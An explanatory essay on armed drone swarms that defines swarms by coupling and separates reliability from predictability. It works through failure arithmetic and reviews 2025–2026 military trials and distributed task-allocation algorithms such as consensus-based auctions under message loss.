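# Swarm autonomy and the predictability of weapon systems

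## What makes a group of weapons a swarm

A swarm weapon is a group of machines, some or all of them armed, in which each machine's actions during a mission depend on what the others do or report. Armed forces are interested in swarms because many cheap machines can search more ground than one expensive machine, and the group can carry on after losing a few members. But fifty drones that react to one another can do things nobody would guess from watching one. The group's reliability (the chance that it completes its task) may therefore rise while its predictability (an observer's ability to say in advance what it will do) falls.

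In its older military sense, swarming means that several units converge on a target from several directions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) give the horse archers of the fourth century as an early case in *Swarm Robotics*, their study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The study is about robots, but it starts with the example of insects. A single ant is almost blind, yet a colony can kill and move large prey. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no agreed definition of a robotic swarm among engineers, companies or diplomats. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have mostly considered a single weapon with a single operator.

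### Autonomy, planning and learning

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that it covers missiles that home on radar emissions, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines. None of these needs artificial intelligence. Once a crew switches on an interceptor battery, for example, it picks out incoming missiles and fires at them without further input. In 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, adding that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is also too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people below.

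Autonomy in this sense and swarming are separate properties. An interceptor battery can be autonomous without being part of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a human operator chooses the target and authorises the whole group to attack, while the drones determine which of them will go, based on distance and payload.

The software in such machines can choose an action in two quite different ways. A planning system uses a model of the world to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A drone's route finder, for example, takes into account a map, the remaining fuel and the zones to avoid, ranks possible routes by a set rule and picks the best. If the search has no random element, anyone with the same map and ranking rule can rerun it and get the same route.

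A learned policy is a rule for turning observations into actions that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. For example, a quadcopter can learn to land on a moving deck. Over many thousands of simulated landings, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it turns camera images into motor commands that set the aircraft down gently. The network contains no map or list of steps that an engineer could read. Many machines combine learning and planning, for instance by using a trained component to recognise objects and a planner to decide where to fly.

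Developers can freeze a learned policy before deployment, so that every flight runs the same network that was tested, or let it keep adjusting in use. Testing covers the policy only as it was at the time, and Lundgren and Wood argue that a system able to alter its own program in real time almost certainly cannot go through the testing that a lawful weapon needs. They therefore object to definitions of autonomy that require learning in the field, because such definitions would rule out every autonomous weapon in advance. Their "almost certainly" leaves room for narrow cases, such as a controller that can only correct its estimate of the wind within fixed limits, but not for a weapon that relearns what counts as a target.

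### Coupling

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a working definition of a swarm as a multi-robot system in which the robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. "Coordinate" is too broad, because it also covers a thousand drones whose movements a choreographer planned a week before takeoff. A sharper test is coupling, which means that one machine's decisions depend on another's state, messages or movements. A group is coupled, and therefore a swarm, if interfering with one machine in mid-mission (removing it, pushing it off course or changing what it reports) would make at least one other machine act differently. Weapons launched together that do not respond to one another are a salvo, however many there are.

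The same test excludes two other groups that people often call swarms. Twenty drones with twenty pilots may coordinate very well, but the pilots do this by talking on the radio, and no drone decides anything based on what another drone does. In a fixed formation, each aircraft follows a stored path that somebody worked out beforehand to produce the shape. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones that, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, had no decision-making autonomy. The test gives a different result for a formation in which each aircraft keeps its distance by watching its neighbour, because a nudge to one aircraft then moves the next.

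A hundred munitions that are launched together and never send each other messages are usually a salvo, but radio silence alone isn't enough to classify them. Fish in a school send no messages either, but each one watches its neighbours, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli count as an implicit form of communication. If every munition ignores the other ninety-nine, the hundred are a salvo, however sophisticated each one is. Two munitions are coupled through their shared surroundings if one senses that the other has already hit a vehicle and turns to the next vehicle as a result. A salvo can still look coordinated, or go wrong all at once, because all hundred munitions carry the same software.

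Two drones that share a target list are a swarm if one can remove a target from the list in flight and the other then skips it. If both carry a fixed list from take-off, they are a salvo. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite would accept a swarm of two, and others want at least forty. Size certainly affects how hard a group is to test and supervise, but even with two drones, what one does can depend on what the other has done.

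A group of ten bodies steered remotely by one computer is hard to classify. If the computer corrects body seven because body three has drifted, then interfering with three does change what seven does. But the computer makes all the decisions, so it makes more sense to treat the whole group as one machine, which stops working as one when the computer or the radio link fails. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli draw a similar distinction. They say that a central controller can belong to a swarm if it is itself one of the robots, but that a group with a human operator as its central controller is arguably not a swarm. If the computer assigns tasks instead of steering, the bodies also make decisions. For example, if body seven is assigned to search the eastern field and has to work out how, its decisions depend on what the other bodies report through the computer.

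Drones can be coupled to different degrees. Those that carry out separate tasks and change course only to avoid collisions are weakly coupled. An observer usually can't tell how strongly a group is coupled. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that without knowing the algorithms, it can be hard to distinguish a swarm from a large group of robots that do not cooperate.

### Four ways to coordinate a group

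Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separately list the ways a swarm can be commanded and the ways its machines can coordinate. The human's order may go to a central controller, a hierarchy of leaders, the whole swarm at once, or machines that each carry a library of stored behaviours, and whichever receives it assigns the tasks. The machines may then coordinate by following a leader, reaching consensus, weighing drawbacks against rewards, or reacting to each other under local rules. Designers can combine the two lists fairly freely. Central and hierarchical command, together with coordination by consensus and by local rules, illustrate the range.

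Under central control, the human gives the order to one robot in the group, and that robot assigns tasks to all the others. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where the tower handles all coordination and the pilots fly their own aircraft. Destroying the controller can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce this vulnerability with a rule for which robot takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but only a robot with the necessary equipment can replace the controller.

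Hierarchical control is useful when a group is too large, or its radio bandwidth too limited, for one controller to reach every member. The human sends orders to several squad leaders, and each leader passes instructions to its own squad. Losing one leader does less damage than it would if that leader controlled the whole group. But orders take longer to reach everyone as the squads grow, and one expert interviewed for the UNIDIR study thought the method works best in small groups.

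Coordination by consensus usually goes with an order that the human broadcasts to the whole group. The operator states what the group should achieve, and the machines divide the work by voting or by auction. A simple auction shows the effect of coupling. Suppose two drones have two fields to search, and the drone nearer the north field takes it while the other takes the south field. Drone A is 3 km from the north field and drone B is 2 km from it, so B goes north and A goes south. If the wind pushes B back until it is 4 km from the north field, A goes north and B goes south. A now flies to a different field even though its position and software haven't changed, and an engineer who had tested A alone would have had no reason to expect this.

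Under local rules alone, each machine reacts to its surroundings and to nearby machines, as starlings do, without needing explicit messages. A human can't direct individual drones, but can give the group a goal, pick one of the behaviours that the designers stored in every machine, or set limits of space and time. The US Air Force encountered this constraint with Perdix, a set of 103 very small drones released from a combat aircraft in 2016. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their own paths in flight, so the planners had to get used to approving a box of airspace instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge that predicting a group which coordinates in this way is extremely difficult. A stored library of behaviours helps, as long as the mission stays within situations that the library covers.

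The human's order therefore gets less specific from the first form to the last, though in all four a person activates the group. People can also stay involved during the mission. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, uncrewed vehicles recommended actions and a human supervisor approved or rejected them. CODE's manager declined to call the vehicles a swarm and compared them instead to a wolf pack or a basketball team. They are a swarm by the test of coupling, though, because they adjust to each other on the way. Groups are also likely to mix the forms, and one might share data by consensus but follow a leader along its route.

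### What armed forces have flown by late 2026

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported no operational robotic swarms, only trials of narrow tasks such as flying in formation, searching an area or patrolling a boundary. Public reports since then include use in combat. News outlets widely reported that Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, and the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukraine was using software from the company Swarmer that lets small groups of drones determine among themselves which one strikes. There are also public accounts of three trials and demonstrations from 2026, though one account comes mostly from the company that sells the software.

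Britain has given the clearest official account. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams, one led by Saab-owned BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, had supplied competing versions for trial in realistic conditions. Dstl says the intended uses include surveillance and reconnaissance. The aircraft are now with the Army's trials unit, which plans further tests into 2027. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters describes true swarms as robots that people command "as collaborative groups", which means that orders go to the group rather than to each robot. Dstl does not explain how the eight aircraft divide the work once they have an order, so how they coordinate remains unknown.

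The American flight of 26 October 2026 is harder to assess. It was part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. The software company Shield AI said its Hivemind program enabled several of these jets to fly in formation and carry out "collaborative" tactics against air targets beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* gives the date and adds that Shield AI did not say how many aircraft flew or which model. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* confirms much less, stating that Shield AI and a second supplier, RTX Collins, have begun semi-autonomous flights in the programme.

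The claim is still plausible because it follows a series of smaller, publicly reported steps. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, reports the company's February announcement of a first flight on a single aircraft of the programme. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the US Navy had already flown two BQM-177A target drones with the same software over a sea range in California on 11 December 2025. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, a virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and directed the two drones to defend patrol areas against simulated intruders. This is top-down coordination by a lead aircraft, and NAVAIR does not say whether either drone also responded to the other.

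UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Even if the software stayed frozen during each flight, it would then differ each morning from the version that testers had examined the day before.

The third event was on 12 November 2026 at the Grafenwöhr training area in Germany. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026) reports that one drone dropped smoke on a target, and a launcher on an uncrewed ground vehicle then sent up a group of drones that struck the target autonomously. The US Army officials it quotes discussed cost, storing drones in containers and keeping soldiers out of danger. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* (2026), crediting US Army Europe and Africa, counts eighteen drones and calls them a swarm. But Chip.pl's *Mieści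 się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów* (2026) notes that the Army has not explained whether the drones worked together during the attack or each carried out a task prepared in advance. If each carried out its own prepared task, they were a salvo rather than a swarm, although the attack could have looked the same from the ground.

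## Reliability and predictability of one machine and of the whole group

An army that buys a group of drones like the one at Grafenwöhr will want it to be both reliable and predictable, whether the group is a swarm or a salvo. People often use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm with older equipment, because a truck that always starts usually also does what its driver expects. But a machine that picks its own targets can have one of these qualities and completely lack the other.

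### Two different properties

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function under stated conditions for a stated time. A search drone might have a reliability of 0.9 for photographing one square kilometre within thirty minutes in light wind. The same drone has a different reliability in a gale or over two hours, so "90 per cent reliable" means little unless the function, conditions and time are also given.

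Predictability is how precisely a given observer can say in advance what a system will do. One way to measure it is to ask the observer for the smallest circle that she is 95 per cent sure will contain a drone in ten minutes' time. The drone is more predictable to her if that circle is 100 metres across than if it is five kilometres across. Her circles must also contain the drone about 95 times in 100, because otherwise she could make it seem more predictable just by drawing smaller ones.

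Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also treats predictability as a matter of degree, but requires the anticipated behaviour to bring about what the user intended, which makes reliability part of predictability. A gun that always shoots a metre to the left is predictable under the first definition but not the second.

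The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, knowledge of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Its example of a reliable system that is hard to predict is a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, set to search for radars. The weapon may detect the right kind of radar signal every time, fly to the source and explode. But the person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether there will be civilians nearby.

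A machine can also be unreliable but predictable. For example, a drone whose worn battery makes it land twelve minutes into every twenty-minute search would have zero reliability for that search, but anyone who had watched it a few times could predict the whole flight.

The ICRC also distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will result. A landmine is very predictable in the narrow sense because it goes off whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines, and the 1997 treaty that banned them, to unpredictability in the broad sense.

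*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance on a task matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a real mission, which depends on the surroundings and the enemy as well as on the software. Technical predictability is therefore closely related to reliability, and a system can have it even if nobody knows how the software works. For example, a learned policy that is fixed after training and lands a quadcopter as gently at sea as it did in trials is technically predictable, even though no engineer can interpret the network.

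Operational predictability can be low even when the software is simple. Suppose a drone explores a network of tunnels by turning left at every junction, and has done so without fault in every test. Its operator still can't predict where it will be in ten minutes if she has no map of the tunnels.

Errors can be predictable or unpredictable too. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two faulty sensors. If testing shows that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that. If an infrared sensor mistakes several warm radiators for a group of people, an error that never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. The two sensors could be wrong equally often, and so be equally reliable, but soldiers can guard against only the first error. UNIDIR (2021)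 uses the term "known unknown" for failures that stem from problems with the data an autonomous system works on. People can expect such failures but can't say what form they will take.

### Predictable to whom, in what detail and how far ahead

Predictability is always relative to an observer. The tunnel drone is unpredictable to its operator, but anyone with a map and the rule about turning left could trace its route. A developer who has the code and the sensor recordings will forecast a flight better than a commander who has had a short briefing, and an enemy who has watched ten earlier attacks may do better than either of them expects. Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that works on limiting autonomous weapons, emphasises the human users because they are responsible for using a system appropriately. The commander is therefore the observer who matters most. She has to foresee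 the weapon's effects, which she can often do without reading any code.

Researchers can also test how well people follow a swarm. A computer might easily forecast a swarm's behavior even when the person supervising it can't. Mobility Engineering's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* reports an experiment on how the control scheme and the pattern of movement affected participants' ability to track swarms on a monitor.

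Forecasts also vary in their level of detail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a range from how one system will handle one user's query to where the whole field of AI will be in several years. An observer of the tunnel drone might want to know its exact sequence of turns, or only that it will stay underground.

Forecasting further ahead is also harder, and more so for detailed forecasts than for coarse ones. Suppose the drone now reaches a fork every minute and goes left or right depending on a draught that only its own sensors can detect. After one minute it may have taken either of two routes, and after ten minutes any of 1,024. But if it flies no faster than 200 metres a minute, the operator can still be sure after ten minutes that it is within two kilometres of the entrance.

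Someone who claims that a swarm is predictable should therefore say to whom, in what detail and how far ahead. No common scale for such claims existed when Holland Michel wrote, and *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists standardised metrics for grading predictability among his recommendations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that anticipating everything a system does is sometimes unnecessary or impractical. A commander who has sent out a hundred search drones may not care what any one of them is doing.

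### How a group can be steadier than its members

In *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen argues that the individual drones in a swarm can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by Halcon. He expects such a swarm to use its drones in innovative ways, which would make it harder to defend against and so more likely to reach its objective. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the benefit depends on how the enemy reacts. Simple arithmetic supports a version of the claim that doesn't depend on the enemy's reaction.

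Suppose 100 machines each have their own sector to search and a 0.9 chance of completing the search. Suppose also that they are independent, so one machine's failure doesn't change the chances of any other. On average the group searches 100 × 0.9 = 90 sectors. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is 3. The total will be between 84 and 96 on about 97 missions in 100. A commander can plan around that range, but nobody can predict which sectors the group will miss. If it misses ten, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, all equally likely.

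So the group's total is much more predictable than any one machine's result. Whether the group is also more reliable than one machine depends on its stated function. The group succeeds about 999 times in 1,000 if it must search at least 80 of the 100 sectors, but only about once in 38,000 missions if it must search every sector, perhaps because a single overlooked sea mine could sink a ship.

A salvo of 100 uncoupled machines would give the same figures, and would probably fit the assumption of independence better than a swarm. Coupling can add a second attempt. Suppose the machines report which sectors remain unsearched, and a working neighbour then visits each of them, again with a 0.9 chance of success. A sector stays unsearched only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in a hundred. The average number of sectors searched rises from 90 to 99, and the standard deviation falls from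 3 to about 1.

The individual machines have meanwhile become harder to predict. Anyone who had read the fixed plan knew that machine 37 would go to sector 37 and then fly home. Now where it goes after sector 37 depends on which of its neighbours failed. Trusilo describes this pattern, which here comes from an ordinary rule for sharing out leftover work. The rule works only if the machines report accurately, because one that wrongly reports its sector as finished will keep the others away.

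### Why rare harm does not average out

Suppose each of 100 machines has a 0.001 chance of making a wrongful strike during the mission, such as hitting a civilian car. Each machine then has a 0.999 chance of making none, and the chance that all 100 make none is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 9.5 per cent, roughly 95 times the chance for a single machine.

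The same two calculations for groups of other sizes, with one attempt at each sector, give these results:

| Machines | Average number of sectors searched | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Chance of at least one wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 360 | 6 | 1.7% | 33% |

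As the group grows, the total number of sectors it searches varies less in percentage terms, but a wrongful strike by at least one machine becomes more likely. The commander cares about the search total, so a sector that one machine finishes makes up for a sector that another misses. If one machine hits someone by mistake, the other machines' correct behavior doesn't make up for it.

Averaging does little to make even the total number of wrongful strikes predictable. A group of 100 machines makes an average of 0.1 wrongful strikes per mission, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, more than three times the average. For that number to vary as little, relative to its average, as the search result of 100 machines, the group would need about 900,000 machines, which would make about 900 wrongful strikes per mission. Improving each machine would also reduce the risk, but for a group of 100 to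 be as unlikely to make a wrongful strike as one machine is now, the developer would have to cut the chance per machine from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.001 are only illustrations. The averages of 90 sectors and 0.1 wrongful strikes hold whether or not the machines fail independently, but the standard deviation of 3 and the 9.5 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike assume that they do. Machines that share software and messages can fail together. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that safe collective behaviour depends on the integrity of each machine's information and of the links through which the machines coordinate. A swarm's developer therefore has to demonstrate that its machines fail independently.

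### Which level matters for which purpose

A commander who wants an area searched should forecast the swarm's combined result. That forecast does not help a helicopter pilot crossing the same airspace, who needs to know where the nearest few drones will be in the next several seconds. Someone living under the flight path cares whether any one drone will strike there, and the commander's legal duties also require some foresight about particular attacks.

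Trusilo imagines a dispute between opponents of swarms, who object that individual drones are unpredictable, and supporters, who point to the reliability of the whole group. He concludes that both positions are valid, depending on the level at which one assesses the system. He is right, but the choice of level is less free than this suggests. A wrongful strike happens in one place to particular people, so a high success rate for the group doesn't answer an objection to that strike.

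Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each robot in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive, and conclude that human involvement has to shift towards the swarm as a whole. An operator would then give instructions to the group, although the harm she most needs to prevent would come from a single robot.

A commander can limit where, when and for how long a swarm operates. The ICRC notes that limits on an autonomous system's task, surroundings, duration and area of use make the consequences of using it more predictable. Such limits rule out some outcomes without anyone having to forecast exactly what the swarm will do. They can also reduce the chance of a wrongful strike. A machine with a 0.001 chance of one over a town might have a far lower chance over open sea.

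*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* (2024) argues that unreliability and unpredictability should affect how, when and where armed forces use such weapons, but can't support a blanket judgement about them. The ICRC agrees that both properties depend on the surroundings and the task, but doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments. The two positions disagree less about the principle than about how many real missions would qualify.

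### Whether trust can rest on predictability

Soldiers have to decide whether to trust the machine beside them. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two kinds of trust. One requires only a judgement that something is predictable or reliable, and it can apply to any artefact. The other is the deeper trust that people place in one another, which comes from understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks argue that soldiers would need this deeper trust in a truly autonomous weapon, because it won't be predictable enough in the complex and changing conditions of war. They think that the current ways of buying weapons, training with them and deploying them prevent such trust from developing.

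Roff and Danks's slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what a system will do, and it works only in familiar situations. Thick trust means knowing why the system will do it, which also helps in new situations. The machines they have in mind are probably near-future ones that respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, so a battery that shoots down incoming missiles would hardly count. They conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy in such machines leads to less trust. They suggest three remedies and suspect that armies may need all of them: a specialist handler, like a military dog's; training the machine with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and a new way of developing and buying such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

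The case against thin trust is stronger than the case for thick trust. The slides concede that these machines have no human beliefs or desires, and that ordinary ideas about reasons may not apply to them, especially to machines that learn. This makes it unclear what a soldier would understand about the machine. The best candidate is its dispositions, since a dog handler learns how her dog reacts to gunfire. But she learns this by watching the dog many times, which looks a lot like thin trust with more evidence. If so, the remedies might still work by making the machine more predictable to one well-placed observer.

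A swarm makes thin trust easier in one respect. The commander of the 100 search drones can trust the group to cover about 90 sectors without understanding why any drone acts as it does, but this is little help to a soldier standing next to machine 37, who needs to know what that machine will do. A handler's knowledge would be harder to acquire, because individual drones are expendable and the handler could know only the group. Overnight software updates of the kind Shield AI expects could also make some of her knowledge out of date.

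Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify*, a Brookings commentary, that American service members' trust in AI rests on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness, and regulatory oversight. None of these involves knowing a machine's reasons, so soldiers may already be giving something like thin trust, whether or not it is justified. However, Lushenko also finds that they generally doubt the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a comparable power. McFarland (2022) observes in *Reconciling trust and control* that regulators in the international talks concentrate on people's capacity to keep a system's behaviour within tight limits, and hardly discuss trusting it to behave as desired.

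## Planning when the plan is shared between machines

Behaviour is easiest to keep within tight limits when one machine plans alone. It has one record of the world, with events in a single order, so an engineer with that record can usually rerun the search and get the same route.

A single planner can still surprise people. Suppose it estimates 20.0 minutes for a route east of a hill and 20.1 minutes for a route west of it. A slightly different wind estimate could reverse the ranking and send the drone around the other side. If the planner treats a village as a five-minute penalty instead of a forbidden zone, it will route the drone over the village whenever avoiding it would add more than five minutes. If it has half a second to search, it returns the best route found by then, which may depend on how busy the processor was. Even a flawless search can send the drone into a new power line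 that is missing from the map. But an engineer can look for all of these problems by feeding different inputs to one program.

### What changes when several machines plan

In the earlier auction between drones A and B, the one nearer the north field searched it and the other went south. Suppose each drone now applies this rule itself, using its own position and the last position it received from the other. The wind pushes B from 2 km to 4 km away from the north field while A stays 3 km away, and A never receives B's message about the change. B calculates that A is now nearer, so it flies south. A still has B's old position and calculates that B is nearer, so it flies south too. Neither drone searches the north field, even though neither has a fault and both applied the rule correctly to the data they had.

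A late message can do the same damage until it arrives, and then make a drone turn round in mid-flight. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If B claims a field and then gives it up, but A receives the two messages in reverse, A's record will show B as the owner of a field that B has abandoned. Numbering each drone's messages solves this, because A can ignore any message from B with a lower number than one it has already received. Numbering doesn't help when two drones claim the same field at almost the same moment, so they also need a common tie-break, such as giving the field to the drone with the lower tail number.

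The group may also split. Suppose a ridge cuts the radio link between six drones and the other four. Each part loses the other's signal, just as it would if the other drones had crashed. If each part takes over the missing drones' sectors, the group searches the whole area twice. If neither does, the sectors of any drones that have crashed stay unsearched. When the link returns, the two parts have to merge different records of what the group has done.

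Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, argue that a group can misbehave without any member reasoning incorrectly, because messages arrive too late or members interpret the conditions for acting together differently. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but the same three researchers and a fourth give an example in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), where they simulated two uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast. In an early version, the vehicles' safety monitors ran on ordinary clock time while the sensors stamped their readings in simulated time, so every reading looked out of date. The monitors block commands when sensor data are too old, so they blocked every command and the whole fleet froze.

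### How fast the possibilities multiply

If one machine can be in any of s states, N machines can be in s^N joint states. With ten states each (searching, returning, low on battery and so on), two machines have 100 joint states, ten have ten billion, and 100 have 10^100. That is far more than anyone could test one by one.

Joint states matter when machines are coupled. An engineer can examine each machine in a salvo separately, ten states at a time, but in a swarm one machine's next action may depend on the state of any other. Designers can reduce the number of combinations somewhat. If the machines are interchangeable and only the number in each state matters, 100 machines have about 4.3 trillion combinations. Designers can also make each machine respond only to its three nearest neighbours, so its rule has to handle only 10,000 combinations of four machines' states. But those neighbours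 respond to their own neighbours, so a change can still spread across the group.

Messages add to the problem because a machine's state includes what it has received. Suppose each machine independently receives an update with probability 0.99. In a group of ten, all the machines then have it 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power 10), but in a group of 100, they all have it only 37 per cent of the time. In the other 63 per cent of cases, at least one machine is planning with old data, and nobody can say in advance which. To raise the group of 100 to 99 per cent, each machine would have to receive the update with probability 0.9999. Sending the update twice achieves this if the two attempts fail independently, but a hill that blocks one transmission will probably block the next.

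A swarm's software may be as deterministic as a single route finder, since an engineer with a complete log of which messages arrived, and when, can often replay the swarm's decisions exactly. But a commander has to predict what the swarm will do before anyone knows which messages will get through.

### Allocating tasks by auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a widely used way to stop machines from choosing the same task. Each machine calculates a bid for each task, such as a score that is higher for nearer tasks. It keeps a table of the highest bid it has seen for each task and which machine made it. Neighbours exchange tables, and each machine replaces an entry whenever it receives a higher bid.

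Suppose three drones are in a line, so that A and C can each exchange messages with B but not with each other. They bid 6, 8 and 9 respectively for searching a farm. At first each drone lists itself as the winner in its own table. After one exchange, A's table shows B's 8, and B's and C's tables both show C's 9. After a second exchange, A has received the 9 through B, and all three tables list C as the winner. If the link between B and C fails before the first exchange, B's table still shows its own 8 as the highest bid, so both B and C fly to the farm.

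As long as bids never change, messages can arrive in any order and be repeated any number of times without affecting which bid is highest. But if a bid can fall, for instance because a drone has drifted away from the farm, the machines need time stamps to tell a new low bid from an old high one.

The version for several tasks is called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each machine first builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, without communicating. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies the method to satellites, notes that these lists often overlap, so the machines then exchange messages to resolve the conflicts. A machine that loses one task also gives up every later task in its bundle. For example, if B planned to go from the farm to a mill and then a bridge but loses the farm, it also gives up the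 mill and the bridge, because its bids for them assumed that it would start from the farm. One lost bid can therefore change the plans of several machines.

Choi and colleagues proved that the machines will settle on an allocation in which no task has two owners. They assumed that a task never becomes more valuable to a machine because of other tasks the machine already holds, and that the machines exchange tables in synchronised rounds over fixed links that connect them all, directly or through other machines. The number of rounds is then at most the number of tasks times the number of links between the two machines furthest apart. For ten tasks and the three drones in a line, the limit is 20 rounds. The allocation is the same as a single computer would produce by repeatedly awarding the best remaining bid. If the machines' information is accurate, the allocation's total score is at least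 half of the best possible.

Under these conditions a shared plan can be as predictable as a central one, at least to an observer who has all the scores. The machines can have different maps of the world because they only compare bids. A drone with an inaccurate map will make an inaccurate bid, but the group will still agree on which drone won.

The condition on the value of tasks often fails in practice. Photographing one side of a bridge may be worth little unless another drone photographs the other side. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues had to extend the algorithm to handle tasks whose value depends on whether or when another task is carried out. In their version, pessimistic bidders wait until another machine has taken the related task, while optimistic bidders bid before then. *An Alloy Verification Model for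 Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) used a formal model to check auctions of this general type under different bidding policies, and found that some combinations made the allocation oscillate, with no guarantee that it would ever become free of conflicts.

In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), the satellites' scores break the condition, so the bids need adjusting. The satellites in command also couldn't finish scheduling in time if they waited for full consensus. The algorithm's message traffic can become a bottleneck in large groups or where bandwidth is scarce, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026).

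### When the messages don't get through

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how lost messages affect such methods. In one experiment, four stationary simulated robots divided ten targets among themselves, exchanging messages for up to 500 rounds. All four had the same correct list of targets and starting positions. Lott and Honary counted how many of 100 trials produced a conflict-free allocation, with every target assigned exactly once, and in how many that allocation then stayed unchanged for more than ten rounds.

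| How the robots divide the targets | Perfect delivery: conflict-free | Perfect delivery: stable | Half of messages lost: conflict-free | Half of messages lost: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction without synchronised rounds | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Claims based on how much each target lengthens a robot's route | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Each robot evolves plans for the whole team and shares them | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
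| Each robot predicts the others' plans and corrects them by message | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each robot calculates the whole allocation itself | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 2009 proof assumes that links work, so the auction's decline does not contradict it. In Lott and Honary's version, the robots send only entries that have changed. This may worsen the decline, because a robot that misses a change may not get another chance to receive it.

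The method in the last row needs no allocation messages in this experiment because all four robots run the same calculation on the same inputs and get the same answer. This is an attractive way to keep a swarm predictable, but it depends on identical inputs, which A and B lacked when both flew south. Once the robots were moving and could miss reports of finished targets, robots using this method made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per ten-target mission under degraded communication.

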